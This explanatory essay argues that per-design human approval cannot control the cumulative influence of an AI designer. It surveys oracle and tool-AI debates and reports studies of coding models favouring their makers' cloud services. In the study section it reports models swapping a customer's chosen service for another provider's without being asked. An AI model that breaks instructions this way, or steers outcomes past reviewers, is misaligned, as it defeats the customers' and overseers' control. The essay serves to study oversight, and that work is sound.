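# Cumulative influence of an AI designer across many individually approved designs

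## How AI-made designs are approved, and the argument that approval is not enough

An AI designer is an AI system that only produces designs, such as circuit layouts, software, laboratory protocols or drawings for a water plant. People or other systems then build, install or run them. Before construction starts, a customer checks each design against a list of requirements and either accepts it or sends it back. This decision is called per-design approval, and it rests on evidence about that design alone. Many writers on AI safety have thought this arrangement safer than letting a capable system act for itself, because a person must approve each design before it takes effect. But if one AI designer supplies thousands of designs, people may check every one and still not control what the designs do together.

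### Oracles, tools and design services

The idea first took the form of an "oracle", a very capable AI that only answers questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, disputed the claim that such a system would need no goals, which its supporters tended to assume. He argued that a system that gives good answers has to pick them from an enormous space of possible responses, and has to decide what to learn and which methods to try. That takes powerful optimisation, which tends to have unplanned side effects. He also asked whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and weigh them as the questioner would. If not, it could give a correct answer without warning of the damage that using it would cause. Yudkowsky did not claim that an oracle was impossible, but he considered building one that worked as intended a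 large unsolved problem.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, revived the proposal in a more concrete form while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His model of a safe system, in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to change the settings or ignore the result. Karnofsky argued that a "tool" and an "agent" differ in only one step. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool prints a summary of what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well. He argued that in most software programmers can separate the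 calculation from the execution, so they can leave the execution out, and the remaining steps give the program no reason to trick its user.

An example in *Tools versus agents* shows the appeal of human approval. An AI asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases. A person who sees both will reject the first. Approval works well here because the bad plan is easy to recognize.

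The institute replied that leaving out the execution step does little about the difficulties in the remaining steps. No planner can examine every possible action, so its answer depends on its search method as well as the stated objective, and the method reaches some kinds of answer more easily than others. The planner's summary can also be hard to check. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, people may have no way to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made the related point that driving directions are probably fine, but people who follow big, complicated plans without understanding them could carry out a takeover without knowing it.

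For AI designers, the remark about search matters more than the takeover story. Karnofsky's scheme assumes that a single action maximises P, but in engineering, hundreds of designs may score equally well on P. Something in the search method then determines which of them the customer sees.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketched how a design-only system might work. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) describes a version in which some components generate candidate designs and others test and score them against physical constraints, criteria and performance metrics. A "curator" adds the designs that are both new and good to a catalogue for use in later tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) includes this in a general picture of advanced AI as many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one agent with plans of its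 own. A design service discusses the job with its users, turns their wishes into a technical specification, then generates, simulates and scores candidates. Designs that survive screening and comparison with rivals may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

Drexler expected such a service to be safe partly because work that does not serve the task takes time and computing power, so developers who select for efficiency will select against it. He also argued that an adviser that aims at results in the world gains by talking the client into its plan, but that developers can instead optimise the advice for its results *given that the client accepts it*. The expected value of an accepted plan does not depend on how likely the client was to accept it, so this adviser gains nothing from pressure or flattery.

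Both arguments work well against a system that pads its work or oversells it, but they are much weaker against a habit of favoring one of two equivalent components. If both do the same job at the same price, the choice wastes no effort, so efficiency gives developers no reason to correct the habit. Advice that is neutral about whether the client says yes can still favor particular components. Drexler himself held that the rest depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

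He also wrote that in design, "effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because systems that provide what people think they want can still have bad outcomes, and competition for market share can reward seductive products. His remedies included monitoring after deployment and AI models that predict what people will disapprove of, so that a design system can catch concerns its customers forgot to mention. Such a model helps when an overlooked feature is objectionable in itself, but if a customer would happily accept either of two components, an accurate model will flag neither.

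Drexler's review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, found that the services picture still fitted AI development quite well. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) surprised him by showing that a single general technology could provide many of them. A road authority and a hospital that buy from separate design services may therefore get designs that reflect the tendencies of the same underlying model.

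### What acceptance tests leave open

Acceptance criteria are the tests and requirements that a design must pass before a customer approves it. For example, a town commissioning a station to pump its sewage up to a treatment works might require that the station move a stated volume per hour, keep running when one pump fails, restart by itself after a power cut, raise an alarm before the tank overflows, stay below a noise limit at the nearest house, and be built within budget.

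Every such list leaves some choices open, including the make of the valves, the order in which the pumps take turns, the format of the logs, and the controller, the small computer that switches the pumps on and off. The controller may be a standard part that any supplier stocks, or it may run software written specially for this station. If the criteria neither test nor limit that choice, it is an unmeasured property of the design.

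A property can be easy to see even if no approval test measures it. An engineer who opens the cabinet or reads the parts list can tell at once which sort of controller is inside, but the town's approval doesn't depend on it. Leaving such properties out is usually sensible, because every added requirement costs money to write and check, and a specification that fixed every detail would rule out good designs along with bad ones. The town can add a thirteenth test to its twelve and measure the property from then on, but somebody has to see a reason to add it first.

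Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raises a broader worry about measurement in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure easily over short periods, but poorly for others. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap because it allows a search through vastly more strategies for the one that scores best. Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing the failures and improving the measures, until the systems became too complicated for human reasoning to repair. In his examples, optimising hard for the measure eventually damages the goal behind it. The pumping station is a milder case, because nothing pushes the controller in a harmful direction. The tests measure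 pumping well, but they leave a choice to whoever designs the station.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 towns each need one station and all buy from the same AI designer. Each design passes the same twelve tests, none of which covers the origin of the controller. Established engineering firms choose a custom-written controller for 50% of such jobs, while the AI designer chooses one for 55%. About 1,100 of the 2,000 stations would therefore be expected to have custom controllers, compared with about 1,000 if the firms had designed them.

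No town has received a bad pumping station. A custom controller may even suit its site better, and half the time a human firm would have delivered one too. The excess of a hundred custom controllers is a property only of the portfolio, meaning all the designs that one designer has supplied to all its customers.

### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on approval alone has five premises and a conclusion.

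1. Acceptance criteria leave many properties of a design open.
2. An AI designer settles some of those properties consistently, and differently from other designers. Such a consistent difference is, roughly, a tilt.
3. Over many designs, the effects of a tilt add up.
4. Per-design approval does not reveal the tilt.
5. Some tilts make owners depend on the designer for repairs and changes.

Therefore people can have control over each design without having control over the aggregate.

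Premise 1 is hard to deny for any object more complicated than a bolt. One can still dispute its importance, since most of the open properties, such as the colour of the cabinet, will never matter to anyone.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and it can be a modest one. "Consistently" means at a steady rate over many jobs, so the designer need not make the same choice every time; in the example, 45% of the AI designer's stations still have standard controllers. There are reasons to expect some tilts. A search method finds some answers more easily than others, a catalogue of past designs makes old choices easy to reuse, and many services can use the same model. But we can't infer from these reasons which properties will have a tilt, or how large it will be. An AI designer that had learned from the firms' work might reproduce their even split almost exactly, and the premise would then be false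 for controllers.

Premise 3 moves the argument from counting designs to considering their effects. A hundred more custom controllers than expected may have no significant effect. They would have one if, for instance, the maker of the standard part lost enough sales to stop producing it, or if technical colleges stopped teaching people to service it. Whether a tilt has such effects depends on the market, and a difference of five percentage points could easily be too small.

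Premise 4 can hold even if all 2,000 officials do their jobs perfectly, since none of them will come across the figure of 55%. An official who finds a custom controller in the plans has no reason to object, because half the established firms would have delivered one too. The argument also grants that the checks never lapse, which is generous. One system administrator, commenting on Karnofsky's post, described routinely letting scripts that had proved reliable act with as little human input as possible. But the premise fails once somebody compares designs across towns, as an insurer or a national regulator might.

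Premise 5 concerns designer dependence, the extra cost or delay an owner bears if anyone but the original designer must repair or change a design. A standard controller has a manual and a pool of technicians who know it, but custom software may be slow for anyone except the system that wrote it to understand. If firms had done the work, the roughly 1,000 towns with custom controllers would have been spread over many firms. With a single AI designer, all 1,100 would depend on that designer for help, and most of that concentration would exist even without the tilt.

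Premises 1 to 4 are enough for a weak form of the conclusion, that the combined result has shifted in a way nobody approved. Premise 5 adds that the shift gives a particular designer influence. It could fail while the others held if AI designers documented their custom software so well that any competent technician could take it over. The towns would still have more custom controllers than the firms would have given them, but no reason to go back to the AI designer. Premise 5 could also hold without the others if a single town had a single awkward machine. That would be a maintenance problem, with no pattern to detect. None of the five premises depends on a claim about what the AI designer is trying to achieve.

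The argument can also hold for one property and fail for another. Showing that the hundred extra controllers make no difference to anybody refutes premise 3 for controllers, but the 2,000 stations also have a log format and a make of valve, each of which needs a separate count.

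## What counts as a tilt, and compared with whom

The AI designer's 55% is a tilt only because the established firms' figure is 50%. If the firms had also chosen custom controllers for 55% of their stations, the 2,000 towns would still have the same equipment, but the designer would have no tilt. A definition of tilt therefore has to name the comparison group.

### The definition

Take an unmeasured property *u* and give it a number in every design, such as 1 for a custom controller and 0 for a standard one. Then choose a reference group, meaning the designers to compare with, and a set of *n* tasks. For each task *t*, write $u_D(t)$ for the value in the AI designer's accepted design, and $u_G(t)$ for the average value in the accepted designs that the reference group produces for the same task. The tilt is the average difference:

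$$\text{tilt}_G(u)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(u_D(t)-u_G(t)\big)$$

For the pumping stations this gives 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05, or five percentage points towards custom controllers. Rejected designs do not count, because nobody builds them. The International Organization for Standardization similarly defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Emory and Grossman (2026) quote that definition in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* and warn lawyers that "bias" can also mean a tendency, a statistical error or unlawful discrimination. A tilt, as defined here, is only a difference, and may be good or bad.

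The comparison must use the same tasks, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose that every designer, human or AI, chooses custom controllers for 80% of awkward sites and 40% of simple ones. If a quarter of the firms' jobs are awkward, their overall rate is 50%. An AI designer with 37.5% awkward sites would reach 55% by following the same practice, so its tilt would be zero despite the higher rate. A town commissions only one design and never sees what a firm would have drawn for the same site, so an investigator has to pay for duplicate designs or match each job to similar ones.

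Customers' own wishes can create the same false appearance of a tilt. If 200 of the 2,000 towns had demanded a custom controller in writing, the controller would no longer be an unmeasured property there, so those towns would drop out of the comparison. The AI designer's count of custom controllers would then fall from 1,100 in 2,000 towns to 900 in 1,800, which is exactly half.

Chance can also produce a 55% share in a small batch. A designer that tossed a coin for each of 20 stations would choose custom controllers for eleven (55%) or more of them about two times in five. A tilt is a difference in long-run rates, so a small batch is poor evidence of one. A single controller that fails in cold weather is a defect, not a tilt. The town can find and repair it without looking at any other design, and it barely changes an average over 2,000 designs.

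Even an investigator who was certain of the five points could not say which hundred controllers were the extra ones. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), a paper on the fairness of algorithmic scores, argues that no purely statistical criterion can show whether an algorithm treated someone a certain way because of the group they belong to. Similarly, no town can show that it got a custom controller because of the tilt.

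### When the consistent choice is simply better

A designer may also choose a part more often than other designers do because the part is better. The same problem arises in online marketplaces, where a company such as Amazon ranks its own goods alongside those of independent sellers. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, argue that a platform does not necessarily show favouritism when it tends to recommend its own products, since those products may be cheaper or of higher quality. They examined Amazon's search results in Germany, France and the UK, and allowed for price, quality, delivery and other features that could justify a higher place. They compared offers from Amazon and independent sellers in eight samples of products that both supplied, and found a significant advantage for Amazon in only one, where its offers were 4.9% more visible.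 Amazon's own-brand goods were between 46% and 49.5% *less* visible than close competitors. Consumers in their survey overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favoured itself.

Haupt (2026) states this idea as a formal condition in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*. *A* records whether a product belongs to the platform, *R* is its place in the ranking, and *Y′* is a sound prediction of how users would respond to it in each possible place. The ranking is free of favouritism if *A* and *R* are independent given *Y′* and the competing offers. This means that once someone knows how well each product would do with users, knowing who owns it doesn't help predict its rank. Haupt applies the same condition to AI agents that shop on a person's behalf. For the pumping stations, the condition would allow the type of controller to affect the AI designer's choice only through how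 well that controller would serve the town.

Haupt measures value by what users do, nearly always a click or a purchase. A town buys a whole station, so there is no click or purchase for the controller alone. Somebody would have to estimate the value of each type of controller from running costs, breakdowns and repairs, perhaps years after approval.

Choosing consistently better than the reference group is still a tilt under the definition used here. The towns have a reason to welcome the better choice, but the maker of the standard part has still lost sales.

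### Four possible reference groups

The same record can look damning or ordinary depending on the comparison. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government had accused a Missouri school district of racial discrimination in hiring teachers. Over two school years, 15 of the district's 405 new teachers (3.7%) were Black. In the surrounding county, 5.7% of teachers were Black, but the figure was 15.4% when it included the city of St. Louis, which had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff half Black.

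With the county alone as the reference group, one would expect about 23 Black teachers among the 405. The shortfall is less than two standard deviations (a measure of how far chance usually moves a count), so chance could plausibly explain it. With the city included, one would expect 62, and the shortfall is more than six standard deviations. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court without choosing between the figures. The trial court was to consider, among other things, whether the city's recruitment had drawn away teachers who might otherwise have applied to the district. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the city plainly belonged in the comparison because about a third of the district's new teachers lived there.

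An AI designer's tilt could be measured against at least four baselines. The rates below extend the invented example, and all the tilts are for the same 2,000 stations.

| Reference group | Custom controllers | Tilt of the AI designer's 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Established engineering firms | 50% | +5 points |
| Other AI designers | 55% | 0 |
| All stations now in service (market share) | 20% | +35 points |
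| Towns that know the consequences and choose for themselves | 60% | −5 points |

The argument in five premises concerns what changes when an AI designer takes over from people, so human practice is the natural baseline. But firms have habits of their own, perhaps because of an old discount or what a senior partner learned at college, so matching their practice doesn't prove that a design is good. Their practice also changes. If firms copy the AI designer's layouts, the two rates converge and the tilt disappears, even though custom controllers keep spreading. An investigator can avoid this by using the firms' practice from before the AI designer arrived, although after ten years that record will include parts that nobody sells any more.

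Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether AI models that write software favour the online services of companies with ties to the model's maker. Their reference group was other AI models with no known ties to any of the services. Popularity, good documentation or the training data might lead any model to choose a particular service, and subtracting the rate at which the reference models choose it removes much of the effect of these shared influences.

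Comparing models with one another is a sensible way to look for favouritism, but it can hide a change that all AI designers make together. In one of the messaging tasks, Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's service and all the others wrote code for Google's. A Google model's tilt on that task is therefore zero. A shared tilt shows up only in a comparison with people or with customers' wishes.

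Market share is usually the easiest figure to obtain, but it rarely covers the same tasks the designer was given. Some stations now in service have designs from thirty years ago, when custom software was expensive, and this could account for most of the 35 points in the table. Recent sales would be a better guide, but a designer could match the market's proportions exactly and still put the wrong controller at half the sites.

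The best standard of service is what customers would choose if somebody asked them and explained the consequences, but it is also the hardest to measure. Reimers and Waldfogel (2023) come close to this standard for online rankings in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*. They point out that it is unclear what rank a platform's favoured products should have without bias, and they compare two ways of deciding. A feature test checks whether favoured products rank higher than others with similar listed features. An outcome test checks whether products in the same place do equally well with customers, since a product that outsells its neighbours probably deserved a higher place.

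In its 2017 playlists of new songs, Spotify ranked songs from major record labels 1.2 places too high according to the feature test, but 4.2 places too low according to the outcome test. Reimers and Waldfogel offer these results as illustrations of method rather than findings about the platforms. They trust the outcome test more because the feature test misses qualities that customers notice but researchers cannot observe. In simulations with such a hidden quality, the feature test was right in 78% of cases and the outcome test in 98%.

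Nobody has a comparable record of towns choosing controllers. An investigator could show a sample of towns both types, with running costs and repair arrangements, and count their choices. But many towns might have no preference, and then their choices would provide no rate for comparison. Designers have the most freedom over exactly this sort of property. Each town would also be choosing for its own station, with little reason to consider whether the maker of standard controllers stays in business.

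I don't think any of these groups is right for every purpose, so a claim about a tilt means little until it names one.

### Hard cases

If the firms spread their orders more widely, a designer that always picks the best-documented part is tilted towards whichever manufacturer writes the best manuals. The rule is still simple and defensible, and towns benefit because more technicians can repair the equipment. It looks more suspect if that manufacturer also owns the designer, since "best documented" could then be a proxy for "made by the owner". Haupt handles such proxies by preventing features that correlate strongly with ownership from affecting a ranking directly. They may count only through their predicted benefit to the user, so good manuals would count for as much as they save on repairs.

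An AI designer's stations can be safer than the firms' but all alike. Suppose the firms divide their orders equally among ten makes of valve, and 2% of their stations have a valve failure each year. The AI designer always uses the most reliable make, which has a failure rate of 1%, so we would expect 20 failures a year in 2,000 stations rather than 40. Any informed town would choose that valve. But a manufacturing fault in that make could stop all 2,000 stations in the same month, compared with about 200 if the firms had designed them. This risk shows up in the tilt of 90 percentage points towards one make, but not in the average failure rate. A national regulator should care about it even if the owner of a single station may not.

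Opposite tilts can also cancel in an average. Suppose that suppliers A and B each get half of the firms' orders everywhere, while the AI designer gives A 70% of the orders in 1,000 coastal towns and 30% in 1,000 inland towns. A's overall share is still half, so the overall tilt is zero. On the coast, however, the tilt toward A is 20 points, which may be enough for local technicians to stop learning B's equipment. An investigator can detect this by measuring each region separately, or by counting stations that use A on the coast or B inland, which make up 70% of the AI designer's stations and 50% of the firms'. Salt air might justify the split, but nobody can assess that until someone thinks to sort the towns by distance from the sea.

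A property that nobody has named is a harder case. For example, all the AI designer's controllers might get the time of day from the same internet server, without anyone ever having asked which one. The tilt already exists under the definition, because *u* can be any property of a design, and an engineer could calculate it years later from stored drawings and code. But under such a broad definition, any two designers will differ in some property, even if only the length of the variable names in their software. Saying that an AI designer has some tilt is therefore almost uninformative. The claim worth testing is that it has a tilt in a property with significant effects, which moves much of what must be proved from premise 2 to premise 3.

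### Style, influence and steering

Human designers have tilts too. An architect may favour brick for forty years, and clients may hire her for that reason. Her tilts, considered apart from their effects, are her style. Influence is the effect a designer's choices have beyond the designs themselves, such as on which parts stay in production or what technical colleges teach. Steering is the narrower case in which a designer's tilts move the aggregate outcome in one direction, whether or not anyone intends it.

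The architect has a strong style but, with only thirty buildings, hardly any influence. An AI designer that designed all of a country's pumping stations and specified a different make of valve every year would have great influence, because manufacturers would hire and dismiss staff to keep up, but it would not steer the market in any particular direction.

Favouritism is often harmless. Reimers and Waldfogel note that few people object when Apple's shops sell only Apple's products or grocers display their own brands prominently. They add that competition limits how far a retailer can go, but a large platform with little competition has no such limit. Emory and Grossman put more weight on purpose and openness. If a teacher challenges a class to roll as many sixes as possible by any means, the students may fairly build a weighted die, but a gambler who secretly uses an identical die is cheating.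 By that standard, an AI designer that published its preference for custom controllers would be closer to the students. Publication would help a town that can order from somebody else much more than one whose last engineering firm closed five years ago.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) also worry about a lack of alternatives, in their case when decisions about people are automated. They argue that arbitrariness is not usually a moral problem in itself. If one employer arbitrarily interviews only people with purple shoelaces, a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, or different ones based on the same data, the same person can lose one opportunity after another. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) relates this repeated exclusion to a broader concern that opportunities are structured so that existing disadvantage causes further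 disadvantage.

Losing orders does not wrong a valve maker in the way that exclusion from work can wrong a job applicant. A five-point tilt also excludes nobody, since 45% of the stations still have standard controllers. The designer that uses a single make of valve comes much closer to excluding companies. If its designs were used for every station in the country, nine manufacturers would lose their whole market for these valves, and people who had spent years learning to make and service them might have to retrain.

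There is also a political objection, which applies even if nobody is harmed. A standards committee that wanted every pumping station to keep its logs in one format would normally publish a draft and hear from manufacturers and towns. An AI designer that uses one format in 2,000 stations could set the standard without consulting anyone. The format might be excellent, but the people who have to use it had no chance to argue for another. This objection is weak while a town can change the format by adding a line to its specification, even if one designer dominates the market. It is much stronger against a smaller designer whose stations stop working when anyone changes the format.

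## What has been measured: the defaults of AI coding systems

Premise 2, that an AI designer settles some open properties consistently and differently from other designers, is easiest to check in software. Most programs depend on libraries, or packages of ready-made code, and many also use paid online services, such as file storage or speech recognition. A customer who asks for a program that turns recordings into text may not name a library or a service, and several of each would pass the same tests. The AI system's choices appear by name in the finished code, so a researcher can cheaply send the same request a hundred times and count the names.

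### Favouring the maker's own services

Several companies that train AI models also sell services that the models can build into a customer's program. Google, for example, makes the Gemini models and runs a large cloud business, which rents out storage, computing power and ready-made functions such as translation. Catal and colleagues built VIBENCH, a test with 20 scenarios in which several providers offer documented services that could do the job. Each scenario has four small tasks, and each task comes in three forms: a plain request, a piece of code with gaps to fill, and a request with a list of suitable services attached. Each of the 13 models did every version five times, which produced 15,600 programs in total.

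Ten of the models have ties to a provider in the test. Google, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba make their own models, and Catal and colleagues paired OpenAI's models with Microsoft's cloud because the two companies are partners. The other three models, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, served as the reference group. A script searched every program for the names of services, and if a program used two providers, each got half the credit. Two of the researchers checked 400 programs by hand and used them to correct the script. The corrected script agreed with their labels on 397 of those programs, but it may do slightly worse on the rest because it was corrected using the same 400.

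The VIBENCH score is almost exactly the tilt defined earlier. For each scenario, it is the share of a model's programs that use the affiliated provider's services, minus the average share for the three reference models. The final score averages these differences, giving more weight to scenarios with more programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs, compared with 28.2% for the reference models, so its score is +18.8 points.

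Ten of the thirteen models also worked as agents, using software that let them create files and run code over many steps. In 2,000 runs they each built small projects of ten files. Four of the ten files repeated the tasks from the single programs, so the two sets of scores are comparable. The other three models, all affiliated, could not work this way, so their second score is blank in the table.

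| Model and affiliated provider | Tilt in single programs (points) | Tilt in whole projects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Microsoft/OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash (Alibaba) | +3.1 | |
| Granite 4.0 H Small (IBM) | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny (IBM) | +2.6 | |
| GPT-5.4 (Microsoft/OpenAI) | +0.5 | +6.9 |
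| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite (Amazon) | −13.8 | |

In single programs, six of the ten models favoured their affiliated provider by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no clear preference either way, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova-2 Lite used their makers' services significantly less than the reference models did. The simple average of the ten scores is only about +3 points.

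But for premise 2 it doesn't matter who benefits, because a rival cloud company loses the same business whether it goes to the model's maker or to somebody else. Nova-2 Lite is an Amazon model, yet it used Google's services in 44.7% of its programs, 16.5 points more than the reference models. IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small has a tilt of only 2.9 points towards IBM, but it used Google's services 13.5 points more than the reference models. A test that measured only favouritism towards a model's own maker would rate both as nearly harmless.

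The reference group is also small, and its three models differ considerably. xAI's model used Google's services in 18.9% of programs, and Mistral's did so in 33.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro used them in 23.8%, so its tilt would be positive compared with xAI's model alone and negative compared with Mistral's. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is more robust because its rate is at least 13 points higher than that of any model in the group.

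The tilts were larger in whole projects. All seven affiliated models had positive scores, averaging about 17 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from −4.5 to +16.3. When Catal and colleagues repeated the experiment with different agent software, the five models from Google, OpenAI and Amazon still had tilts of 8 to 37 points. Granite 4.0 H Small fell to +0.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to −0.9, so the small positive scores for IBM and Alibaba may come more from the agent software than from the models. It is unclear why agents have larger tilts, because the experiment counted choices without examining their causes. Catal and colleagues warn against inferring any intent from the scores.

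### Early choices and lists of alternatives

The later files in each project tested whether an early choice of provider spreads to unrelated tasks. If the first file had to send messages, for instance, later ones might have to translate text or check it for unsafe content, which any provider's service could do. In projects where Gemini 2.5 Flash had used Google in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of the choices in the later files. The figure was 79.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 66.1% for Nova Pro and 51.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, but only nine of its projects had begun with an Alibaba service.

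The first file can't be credited with the whole 90.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 71.4% of the four files that matched the single programs, so it would probably have used Google in many of the later files however the project began. A better test would compare these later files with those from projects that started with another provider. Staying with one provider can also be good engineering, because the customer then needs only one account and one set of passwords. Even so, a customer who approves the first file may in effect have chosen the provider for most of the project.

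Listing the alternatives in a request doesn't reliably remove a tilt. In single programs, a list cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's tilt from +30.9 points on plain requests to −3.5, which is not significantly different from zero, but it raised Nova Pro's from +4.9 to +16.8 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from +1.0 to +9.1. In whole projects, a list cut Nova Pro's tilt from +51.0 to +10.6 but left Gemini 2.5 Flash's at about +39.

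The contents of the list had a much larger effect. In a further test, Catal and colleagues left the affiliated provider's service off the list, although the request still allowed the model to use any suitable service. In whole projects, use of the affiliated provider fell from 34.9% to 0.7%. The figure was 67.3% when the service came first on the list and 30.2% when it came last, though in single programs the order had no consistent effect. These tilts are therefore strongest where the customer has expressed no view, as in premise 1. A town that merely suggested three makes of controller might find that nearly all its designs used one of them.

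### A few popular choices

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) had already found that models from 2024 relied heavily on a few providers. The researchers gave seven models 17,014 requests covering 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, payments and cloud hosting. Some requests asked for a new program and others for changes to existing code. For the new programs, the researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 if every provider is used in the same number of programs, and approaches 1 if a single provider among many is used in all of them.

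Suppose ten providers could do a job and a model writes 90 programs. If each provider gets nine, the index is 0. If one provider gets 81 and the other nine get one each, we calculate the index by ranking the providers from least to most used, giving them the weights −9, −7, −5 and so on up to +9, and multiplying each weight by that provider's number of programs. The nine rarely used providers contribute a total of −9 and the popular one contributes 9 × 81 = 729, which add up to 720. Dividing this by the number of providers times the number of programs, 10 × 90 = 900, gives 0.80.

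The median in the study was also 0.80. Speech recognition was the most concentrated scenario, with more than 78% of the programs using Google's service. But a Gini index of 0.80 doesn't always mean that one provider dominates. The index would also be 0.80 if four out of 20 possible providers split all the programs equally. A high index isn't evidence of a tilt either, since human programmers might rely on the same popular services just as heavily.

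To see whether the models simply followed the market, Zhang and colleagues compared some of their results with a report on market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%. In code for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon's services in just over 30% of cases but Azure in only 2%. With the market as the reference group, that is a tilt of about 21 points away from Azure. Different tasks may explain part of the gap. Large organisations that already run Microsoft systems probably account for some of Azure's sales, while the models were writing short Python programs and were asked for "open-source services".

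Requests to alter existing code leave the model less freedom, because the customer has already chosen a service. Yet in 11,582 of 571,057 answers to such requests, about 2%, the model replaced that service with another provider's without being asked. One of the researchers had met the problem in their own work when Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked to fix a bug in a program that used the free speech recognition tool Dragonfly, rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. Google was the most common replacement overall, but it accounted for only 14.9% of the cases. Replacing a service breaches the customer's instructions, unlike changing a property that nobody measures, and a careful reviewer can catch it. However, 87% of participants in a user study by Zhang and colleagues failed to notice such a replacement unaided.

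Models also rely on familiar libraries, but in one study they used about as many different libraries as the benchmark's own solutions did. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use a library without saying which. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. Twist and colleagues consider this surprisingly few, given that more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025, but the benchmark's solutions to the same tasks use only 34.

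There is better evidence of a preference for NumPy, a library for numerical calculations. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks don't use NumPy, but the models' answers used it in 192 of them. The instruction to use some library may have raised the number, though the models had similar preferences when Twist and colleagues worded the request less strictly. The extra library usually does no visible harm, and a customer who tests whether the program gives the right output would accept it.

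The choice of programming language can matter more. Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for five projects, including a fast trading platform, for which Python is a poor choice because it runs slowly. The models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language well suited to fast and secure programs. When the same models were asked to rank the best languages for each project, their rankings only weakly predicted the languages they then used. An investigator therefore has to identify an AI designer's tilts by counting the choices in its designs, because what it says about its preferences may be wrong.

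These studies include no baseline from established firms, such as a count of the services that a group of software firms chose when given the same commission. The benchmark's solutions come closest, but they are not a sample of professional work.

### One agent's default tools

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to recommend tools in four newly started projects. A typical question was "i need a database, what should i use". They asked each question three times with each of three Claude models and collected 2,430 answers. Claude Code also read the answers and identified a main recommendation in 2,073 of them, so mistakes in its reading could have affected the results.

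Some recommendations hardly varied. To test new code automatically, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 answers, and for payments it chose Stripe in 64 of 70. In 88 answers, it never recommended Redux, a well-known tool for keeping track of data in web applications, as its main choice, although it mentioned Redux in 23. Other choices depended on the project. For hosting, Claude Code chose Vercel every time for both JavaScript web projects, but chose Railway in 82% of answers for the Python project. In 12% of all recommendations, it proposed writing custom code instead of using an existing tool.

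These figures show that Claude Code has defaults, but without a reference group they don't show that it has tilts. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that a tool may appear often because it is better or only because the training data mentions it more. When asked the same question three times, Claude Code gave the same recommendation each time in 73% of cases. Rewording a question changed the leading tool in about a quarter of cases. The recommendations are consistent enough for premise 2, but the next customer's result is often hard to predict.

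The defaults can also change quickly between models. For connecting a JavaScript program to a database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended a tool called Prisma in 79% of answers. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it in 40%, and Opus 4.6 always recommended a newer tool, Drizzle, instead. Each percentage is based on few answers, but the shift away from Prisma is clear. Engineering firms usually change suppliers one at a time, over years. If the company that makes an AI designer replaces its underlying model, thousands of customers could get a new default in the same week, and any earlier measurement of the designer's defaults would be out of date.

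Amplifying (2026), the company that published the survey, sells software vendors a service that measures how often coding agents choose their products and helps them get chosen more often. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agents' defaults are strong and important. The survey publishes its counts and lists its own weaknesses, which makes it more useful than an ordinary advertisement, but it would be worth repeating independently. Amplifying's business is also a reason to think defaults may change after training. If better documentation makes an agent choose a product more often, suppliers can compete to bias the agent in ways its maker never planned.

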